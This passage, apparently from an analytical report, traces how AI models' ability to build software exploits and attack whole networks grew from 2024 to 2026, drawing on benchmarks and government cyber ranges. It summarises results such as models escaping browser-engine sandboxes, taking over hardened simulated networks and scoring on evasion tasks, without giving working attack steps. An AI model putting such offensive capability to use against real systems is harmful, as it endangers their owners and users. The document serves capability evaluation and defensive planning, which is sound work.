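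Mythos Preview also had the advantage of adjusted instructions, which the other models did not receive. Anthropic ran the tests of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Even so, the count of 157 exploits understates how well Mythos Preview did, because some of the flaws cannot be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% are probably exploitable. If 65% are, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of them.

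### ExploitBench, scored rung by rung

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit. It uses 41 published flaws in V8, with the engine's protections left on. For each flaw, the model gets the fix and 300 turns to develop an exploit. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers that correspond to the rungs described earlier. The software rearranges memory between checks so that a model can't pass by copying an address from a published exploit.

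The table shows the number of flaws on which four of the nine models reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Stage reached | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 21 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 10 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained access outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
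| Ran its own code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

On an all-or-nothing score, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are tied at zero and Mythos Preview has 44%. A score could instead give partial credit, with equal weight for each tier above the first. The first tier would not count because the fix shows where the flaw is, which makes that tier very easy to reach. Sonnet 4.6 would then score 19%, Opus 4.7 22%, GPT-5.5 26% and Mythos Preview 68%.

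Partial credit shows differences between models that look equally incapable under all-or-nothing scoring. It also reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 18 against zero to a factor of between two and four. Mythos Preview is still 42 points above GPT-5.5, which is only 7 points above Sonnet 4.6. The scoring rule doesn't explain the whole apparent jump, because Mythos Preview would then be only slightly ahead on the lower rungs, and it is far ahead from the third rung up.

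Mythos Preview made large gains over GPT-5.5 at each step, although even small gains can add up to a large gain in completed exploits when an attack takes several steps in a row. Mythos Preview gained controlled access to memory on 35 of the 37 flaws it triggered, compared with about half for GPT-5.5. It then got out of the sandbox on 21 of those 35 flaws, compared with 2 of 13 for GPT-5.5.

Of the eight public models in the test, four rarely or never controlled memory inside the sandbox. The other four did, but struggled to leave it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled memory inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, more than any other public model, but never got out. Lee and Brumley argue that the models were limited by their reasoning, not their budget, because many failed attempts ended with turns left. Extra help made little difference to the hardest steps. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5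 ran its own code on one flaw. With reminders to keep working, it controlled memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but got out on only one.

### Whether the lower rungs moved first

ExploitBench tested nine models, all current in spring 2026. Its results show where those models got stuck, but not the order in which earlier models became able to complete each step. Finding that order would require testing older and newer models on the same flaws.

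Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, compared models at Anthropic using 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Given only the fix and two builds of the engine, Opus 4.5 produced a crash for 2 of the 18 flaws, the later public model Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. The models then tried to turn crashes into full exploits. Opus 4.5 built none, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, Opus 4.8 two, and Mythos Preview eight.

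Opus 4.8 was therefore close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but far behind at building exploits. But counting the flaws that each model crashed at least once understates Mythos Preview's lead at causing crashes, and so how much that skill had improved. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview caused a crash every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so on only one.

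The contrast was sharper on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which the models had no source code. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could each crash the system with 13 flaws, Opus 4.8 with 15 and Mythos Preview with 18. Mythos Preview gained full control with eight flaws, and the other three models with none. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the pieces of an exploit but could not join them. Microsoft published all 21 flaws after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the exploits.

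These eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview's 18 crashes had cost roughly $2,200 in total, or about $120 each, so the final stages were much more expensive even for the model that could reach them.

A third comparison had a different result at the lower levels of severity. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 is full control of what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5. The number of low-grade crashes therefore more than doubled in the same release that raised the number at grade 5 from zero. However, the models had to find these flaws themselves,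 so the rise in simple crashes partly reflects skill at finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

Together, the results suggest that models climbed the ladder in two stages. Their ability to cause crashes, as measured by CyberGym, rose from 12% in February 2025 to around 70% in February 2026, before any of them could regularly take control of a well-protected browser engine. The gap between the middle rungs and the top was much shorter. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the V8 sandbox. If that is right, the third rung came within reach about two months before Mythos Preview reached the top. This finding is weak evidence about timing, because ExploitBench included hardly any older models, and one of those was the small Haiku 4.5.

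AI ability rose steadily on the lowest rungs first, then quickly on the middle and upper rungs together. Crash results showed no break in April 2026, but there were almost no full exploits of hardened software before then.

### Softer targets fell earlier

Before Mythos Preview, models had already reached the highest level of exploitation on easier software. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a test in which Heelan gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The test had six scenarios with various modern protections and goals. The two models built more than 40 distinct exploits, with GPT-5.2 solving every scenario and Opus 4.5 all but two. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 about three hours and 50 million tokens. Rohlf's objection to the 2024 results does not apply here because no public exploit existed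 for the flaw.

Heelan stressed that QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the protections instead of breaking them in a new way. For most of the work, the limit was also 30 million tokens per attempt, compared with three million in the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues. Still, the result makes the advance in spring 2026 look less sudden, because models could already build complete exploits for a small target months before Mythos Preview could build them for some of the most carefully protected software in the world.

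Measuring hacking ability in dollars can make progress look more like a leap. Cheng and colleagues add up the simulated money each model steals on an updated version of SCONE-bench, a test of programs that hold money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Much of this gap arose because only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 programs, and success on one or two valuable targets could change the total by millions.

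The evidence of a jump is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. The same models attempted the same flaws under similar limits, and Mythos Preview's lead remained when testers gave partial credit. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend supports this, but the estimate is based largely on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and other tests on which the model did especially well.

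Later results, including the modest gain from Mythos 5, do not show a second jump of that size. In June, Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, the best public Claude model at the time, still lagged well behind Mythos Preview at the top of the ladder.

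## Attacks across a whole network

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. The data the attacker wants may be on another machine with its own accounts and defences, and reaching it can take dozens of steps that depend on one another.

### What a network adds to a puzzle

An attacker on a network has to decide which machines to attack and in what order, remember which account gives access to which machine, and notice when an earlier conclusion was wrong. *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's description of its test of multi-stage attacks, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between routes or recover from their own errors. For example, Irregular saw models lose track of earlier findings, follow dead ends and attempt actions that were impossible in the network's current state.

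AISI began building its own ranges well before any model could finish one. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (February 2025) that the institute had previously adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles. These were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems, and they poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

### Halfway through The Last Ones, and then to the end

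In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the attacker tries to steal data from a protected internal database. Along the way, the attacker surveys the network, exploits vulnerabilities, steals login details, moves between machines and takes programs apart to see how they work. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to McFadyen and colleagues, so testers can see how far a failed attack got.

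Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and completed the attack in none of its ten runs. Two months later, according to AISI, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a little over a third more, and completed the attack in three of ten runs.

Most of the rise in the average came from Mythos Preview's three complete runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220, and the three complete runs made up 96 of those. The seven runs it failed to complete therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the overall average of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

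### Reliability on each step

The earlier 32-step calculation, in which a model completes each step independently with probability p and a single failure ends the run, also predicts average progress. The model completes the first k steps with probability pᵏ, so the average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
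|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% increases the average number of steps completed by half and multiplies the chance of finishing by 2.7. Steady gains in reliability could therefore produce something like the results of spring 2026, when average progress rose moderately and the number of complete attacks rose much more.

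The calculation fits the details less well. To average 16 steps, Opus 4.6 would need to be about 95.3% reliable on each step, and it would then finish about 22% of its runs. It finished none of ten, which would happen by chance a little under one time in ten. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to 97.6% reliability on each step and a finishing rate of about 46%, but it finished only 30%. Both models finished less often than expected from their average progress, though ten runs are too few to make much of either shortfall alone.

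The most likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others. For example, a model might always complete every step of a range except the 17th. If it never gets past that step, it averages 16 steps and never finishes, as Opus 4.6 did. If it gets past in 30% of runs, it finishes 30% of them and averages 20.8 steps, close to Mythos Preview's 22. The real range is surely more complicated, and many other patterns could produce the same two averages. But this pattern also fits the seven incomplete runs, which a uniform gain in reliability does not easily explain. Mythos Preview may have been better at a few difficult steps in the middle of the attack, and earlier models may already have been capable of the rest.

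Early steps also affect later ones. A model that misunderstands the network's layout early on may waste effort on every later step, and one that finds an administrator's password may have an easier time from then on. As a result, some runs go very well and others very badly. For the same average progress, this variation would produce more complete attacks than the simple calculation predicts, so it can't explain why Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview completed fewer.

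The assumption that one failure ends the run is the least realistic of all, because agents can try again. If a model succeeds on half its tries at each step and gets five tries per step, it completes each step 97% of the time and the whole range 36% of the time. With ten tries per step, it completes the whole range 97% of the time. A model could go from occasional to almost certain success by making more tries, without getting any better at a single try. Retries help much less when the model lacks the right idea, because later tries then fail for the same reason as the first.

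### A newer checkpoint and a second range

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. On its own, the increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing each run, their totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The results on Cooling Tower make the improvement more convincing. This range simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in three of ten runs. AISI noted at the time that the first checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of the network, before reaching the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems, and the newer checkpoint's success may have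 come as much from getting through the office network as from knowledge of control equipment.

In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Gentic.news reported an earlier count of two in ten. By either count, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which supports AISI's view that the spring's gains were not confined to one company.

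### Zero Energy

AISI planted attack routes in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, but not in Zero Energy, which it spent five months designing, building and securing. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The office, management and research parts of the network have separate systems of Windows accounts. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators' work, and software that monitors the computers for signs of attack.

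The models started on a machine connected to this network, without internet access or login details for the company's Windows systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

| Model | Released | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
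| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, and said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both successful models.

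Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. That may be partly because an attacker on those ranges could follow a planted route with known techniques, and so had little reason to do original research. The behaviour is good evidence of what the Astra models can do, but weaker evidence that earlier models could not do any of it.

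### How hard the network was

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

The network also had no security staff watching it, and no human or AI system responded to the attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice the intruder and shut it out. The machines did have automated protection, so the models faced more resistance than on The Last Ones, but the test doesn't establish whether people would have detected them.

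The most awkward limitation is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines on the outer edge of the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with the foothold of an attacker already inside. Nobody planted a route on purpose, but the error removed the outermost layer of defence. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

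Two other features made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. This may have made it harder or easier to attack, since the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

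Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a different kind of target and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". It gave the model individual products, such as browsers and mobile devices, in which the model might have to find a new flaw. A network has many machines, accounts and connections, and a weakness in how they fit together may be enough for an attack to succeed. This difference and the foothold make it plausible that the same model could defeat a hardened network every time and still fail against the hardest single products.

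None of these limitations obviously explains the difference between the models. AISI turned off the safeguards of all three and did not indicate that the setup error helped only some of them. The limitations make Zero Energy an easier target than the word "hardened" implies, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to break into it.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

The clearest apparent jump in the record is a change from failing every run to succeeding in every run within about two months. A wide range of actual changes in ability could have produced this result.

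Eleven successes in eleven runs are reasonably compatible with any true success rate above about 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol made ten attempts, ten failures would be compatible with any rate below about 26%. The true success rate could therefore have risen only from about 26% to 76%, or from zero to nearly 100%. Under the simple calculation, if breaking into the network took 20 equally difficult steps, the smaller change would require reliability on each step to rise from about 93.5% to 98.6%. The model would then make about a fifth as many errors, which is a large improvement but does not amount to a new skill.

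The apparent size of the jump also depends on how long testers let the models run. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more. Under a 24-hour limit, at most five of its 11 completed runs would have succeeded, compared with at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12. The success rate would then have risen from zero to below one half in September, and risen again in November. The longer limit allowed GPT-6 Astra to score 100% straight away. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

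The success rate could not rise any further after September, but runs kept getting faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 36% as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 39% as much. That is fast progress for two and a half months, though time and cost also depend on how fast OpenAI runs each model and what it charges.

A more serious gap is that AISI tested only OpenAI's models. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol shows where OpenAI's series stood in July, but the best models may have been more capable. Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in April, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. If either could have broken into Zero Energy, the best models would have crossed this threshold months before September, and the change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would partly reflect OpenAI catching up. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range, and testing the spring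 checkpoints of Mythos Preview would be particularly informative.

Zero Energy's result also cannot be placed on a trend line. AISI could not quantify how much harder it was than The Last Ones, so there is no way to calculate when the earlier trend would have reached that difficulty. Failed runs cannot be compared by how many steps they completed, as they can on the 32 steps of The Last Ones, because Zero Energy has no planned route and therefore no fixed list of steps.

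### Tests with scores in between

Results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, show more gradual growth. Irregular maps the choices attackers faced in real incidents and what each choice required, then builds new simulated organisations in which a model has to make similar choices. Some include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. The scenarios are private, so models cannot have memorised published solutions.

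Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios. The later scores come from the company's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The table compares them with the same models' success on single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Model | Single tasks | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 0% |
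| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average was 59%, so it still failed about two attempts in five. The set is small, and Irregular may have changed some of the single tasks between the first assessment and the last, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, models were clearly already good at single tasks when they could not complete any of the scenarios, and they improved most on the scenarios during 2026.

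Better performance on single tasks does not fully explain this. If a scenario were just eight such tasks in a row, a number that reproduces GPT-5.6 Sol's score, we would expect GPT-5.2-Codex to score 17% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. GPT-5.2-Codex actually scored zero, which suggests that it had trouble joining the tasks together. GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, which suggests that even a model that gets every single task right can fail a full scenario.

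Weakness at avoiding detection may be one reason. On Irregular's separate evasion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Since evasion barely improved while the scenario score doubled, the scenario gain must have come from other skills, perhaps better planning and recovery from errors. Nobody was monitoring the network in Zero Energy. On a monitored network, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra might have looked much smaller, because the two models were about equally good at evasion.

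CyScenarioBench and Irregular's zero-day tasks, on which the number solved rose from 34 to 86 of 226, show the size of the improvement better than Zero Energy does because they have more than one target. The share of successful attacks roughly doubled in two months, which is very fast progress, but doubling from 27% is different in kind from succeeding for the first time.

A comparison of many companies' models also found plenty of intermediate scores. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an index from the US consultancy Booz Allen, which ranked 18 models by what they did on a network. Claude Mythos scored 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Several others scored between 36 and 38, and the lowest got 4. Four models took full control of the network's Windows accounts, and four more moved between machines without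 getting that far.

The index also had a harder test, in which the models started without a stolen employee login, and only Claude Mythos passed. The full index shows a spread of ability with Claude Mythos well ahead, but that test alone would suggest that it had an ability the other 17 models lacked. The exact scores deserve some caution because, as the article's title suggests, the ranking changed when Booz Allen gave a weaker model extra software. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below Claude Mythos, which is another reason to doubt that Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows how capable the best models were that summer.

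### The NCSC's "step change"

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results, and called them a "major step change" in the title of its response. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as describing "a significant step up in cyber capability" and summarises its advice to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. But the NCSC's subtitle refers to the "unrelenting progress" of the leading models, which suggests continuing improvement more than a single jump.

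The two descriptions are compatible if "step change" refers to what defenders now face. In April, AISI could say only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks, and it did not know how the model would do against well-defended ones. By December it had seen two models defeat a network that followed many standard security practices, typically for a few hundred dollars or less. An organisation that had relied on those practices to keep out AI attackers has reason to reconsider its defences, whether the ability arrived in one release or built up over several.

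The Zero Energy results are not enough to show a "step change" in the underlying ability. AISI's own description, "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", fits the evidence better. Complete attacks appeared suddenly on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, but average progress on The Last Ones and scenario scores from the same period rose in large, uneven increments. AI's ability to chain steps across a network probably improved faster in 2026 than its ability to solve puzzles or find flaws, but the evidence for a sudden jump is weaker than it is for building exploits.

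## How much came from better tools and larger computing budgets

AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same network, so the older model served as a control. Many earlier comparisons had no control. New scores often came from tests with a better agent scaffold, a larger token budget or more attempts, so some apparent jumps may have been abilities that older models already had but earlier tests hadn't revealed.

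### Project Naptime

Early in 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small artificial programs with memory flaws. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would exploit the flaw or crash the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise its answer. The best average scores were 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and 0.24 on more advanced memory flaws. Meta's team concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

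In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, repeated these tests with a scaffold called Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep. It let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, use Python for exact calculations and run the program in a debugger. If an input failed, the model could check what had happened and adjust the input. Each attempt allowed up to 16 steps, and software checked the result. The best scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

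These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the tools, because Meta's figures are for single attempts and Google's are for the best of up to 20. But Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's original test, which allows a fairer comparison. These are their scores for buffer overflows.

| Model | Original setup, one attempt | Naptime, one attempt | Original setup, best of 20 | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
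| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

If GPT-4 Turbo gets only one attempt with or without Naptime, most of the gain on buffer overflows remains, but very little of the gain on the advanced memory flaws does. On the advanced flaws, once both setups used the same software to detect crashes, the model scored 0.32 on a single attempt without Naptime and 0.36 with it. Naptime helped more over 20 attempts, raising the score from 0.42 to 0.76, but some of the programs contained an easy flaw that Meta had not intended. With that flaw removed, the 20-attempt scores were 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it.

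The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to combine several tools correctly to benefit from Naptime, which smaller models often fail to do. The instructions also made the task harder by not mentioning that there was a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying there was, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

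### Palisade's re-tests of InterCode

GPT-4 solved 40% of the high-school hacking puzzles in InterCode in 2023. Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA reached 72%. In December 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 95%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* based that figure on 81 solved puzzles out of the 85 that Palisade considered usable, with up to five attempts at each.

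Palisade's simple agent wrote down a thought before each command, made a plan partway through, kept its full history and had 30 turns instead of 10. Palisade also installed the programs that the model kept trying to use. With any one of the tested improvements removed, the agent solved three to eight fewer puzzles, so no single improvement was essential.

The best evidence that the agent caused the improvement comes from GPT-4o. In the original setup, it solved 26 of the 85 puzzles with one attempt and 43 with ten. In Palisade's agent, it solved 79 with only five attempts and no help from a stronger model.

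Some of the solutions may have been in GPT-4o's training data. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, the agent got nine right, although seven of those puzzles may have been easy. Memorised answers can't easily explain the rise from 26 to 79, because the same model took both tests. However, extra attempts give a model more chances to recall an answer.

The original setup also made a newer model look worse than an older one. With one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 puzzles, while the newer GPT-4o solved only 26. GPT-4 solved 53 with ten attempts, so more attempts alone could already produce some of the later gain in 2023. The rise from 40% to 95% is therefore poor evidence that the models themselves became much better at hacking in those years.

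### Prize contests and cheap improvements

Palisade then invited other people to build better agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests held in March 2025. For the first, Palisade chose 20 puzzles, expecting its own older agent to solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The team behind one of those four had spent about 500 hours on it, while another entrant had spent 17 hours adapting existing agents. The prizes totalled $7,500.

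The second contest had 62 harder puzzles. The best agent solved 20, while Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two. Petrov and Volkov blame their agents' software, which was not designed to interact with other machines. About two-thirds of the puzzles required this. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, it would have reported a top score of at most 8% instead of 32%. But the agents also used different models, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

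Petrov and Volkov estimated from the second contest that AI agents could solve half of the puzzles that took a typical human participant about an hour. That one-hour horizon is ten times the one Peters estimated a few months later. Peters's use of single attempts and faster human timings probably explains some of the difference. The contest timed participants from when they opened a puzzle, so its timings included any breaks.

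Attackers can also improve an agent themselves. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight Qwen model that solved 58% of 36 InterCode puzzles on a single attempt. They spent less than $36 on eight hours' use of one high-end graphics chip and raised the score to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. Training it on 33 of its own successful attempts also helped, including on puzzles outside the training set.

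Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is easy to check. But the higher score counts a success on any of several attempts, and an attacker may not get several tries at a login page that locks after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found larger gains when the agent could restart from the same point. Additional turns within an attempt helped less and less, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

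These results make charts that plot a model's score at its release date harder to interpret, because people may be able to do more with the model for months afterwards, especially if they have its weights and can retrain it.

### What more tokens buy

Longer runs can raise a score even if the scaffold stays the same. AISI found that success on its puzzles rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget T:

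success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about b percentage points, until the score approaches 100%. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

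This pattern arises partly because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. According to AISI, the tokens needed grow in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. If a test has similar numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, each doubling of the token budget gives agents enough tokens for another group.

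The gains from larger budgets vary between tests and models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished attempts at Cybench puzzles to calculate what each model would have scored if testers had stopped it earlier. Most models had almost reached their final score after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving puzzles after more than 800. On a test of defensive security work, larger budgets made no meaningful difference.

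Token budgets have a large effect on time horizons. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus had estimated. If Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed, some of the gain would come from second attempts, but the effect of the larger budget is probably still substantial.

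In May 2026, AISI could calculate horizons only with its limit of 2.5 million tokens, but by July it had a statistical method that worked at higher success rates. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, which is longer than any task in AISI's May set.

A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at AISI's February rate. That is almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

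Larger budgets are also affordable. The average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Heelan argued in January 2026 that people should prepare for a time when a group's hacking is limited more by how many tokens it can use than by how many hackers it employs.

### Old and new models in the same setup

A study by RAND, a US research organisation, shows why the effects of better tools and better models can be hard to separate. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that people almost never solved in eight hours with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These models were newer, and they could also run commands themselves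 instead of advising a person. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much each change mattered.

Irregular's late-2025 results also don't separate gains from better models and gains from better tools. AISI reports that success on Irregular's hard tasks rose from almost zero to roughly 60%, but Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes new models working with improved scaffolds.

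Running the old and new models with the same scaffold and budget separates the effect of better models from that of better tools and larger budgets. If the old model catches up, it already had the ability, and the apparent jump came from discovering it late. Any remaining gap is due to the models. The table shows the results of this comparison for several of the rises in this record.

| Apparent jump | Comparison in the same setup | How much remains |
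|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 40% in 2023 to 95% in 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the original simple agent | None; GPT-4o scored lower |
| Irregular's hard tasks, near zero to about 60% | Older and newer models with 1,000 turns each | Some, but the amount is unclear |
| AISI's puzzle horizons, spring 2026 | All models with one simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens | All |
| The Last Ones, 16 steps to 22 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens | All |
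| ExploitGym, 15 exploits to 157 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with equal time | Probably most |
| Surge in reported flaws, spring 2026 | None | Unknown |

To examine the late-2025 rise, AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their own tasks, using the same type of scaffold and much larger computing budgets than usual. Both groups of models improved, but the newer ones improved more. AISI could not say precisely how much of the rise was due to the scaffold and how much to the models.

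McFadyen and colleagues made a broader comparison of ten models, ranging from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts at 71 puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the software reported whether it had succeeded. Newer models solved more of the puzzles, especially the harder ones. They also succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the puzzles they could solve.

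OpenAI attributed its models' rise from 27% to 76% in 2025 largely to compaction. But when McFadyen and colleagues gave every model, including GPT-5, a compaction tool, newer models still did better overall. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the earlier trend on AISI's puzzles with the same scaffold and token limit as the older models, so larger budgets can't explain their lead.

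The same is true of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, although the date of the first complete attack depends on the token budget. AISI had also run several earlier models with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens. A complete attack needed 30 million, so if AISI had limited Mythos Preview to 10 million too, it would have recorded only partial progress in April 2026.

Better tools and larger budgets also do not fully explain Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress on ExploitGym long before its time ran out, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap. Mythos Preview's adjusted instructions may have helped it there, but it also led on ExploitBench. No such comparison exists for finding unknown flaws, so Project Glasswing's spending may explain much of the surge in those discoveries.

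### When newer models gain more from extra tokens

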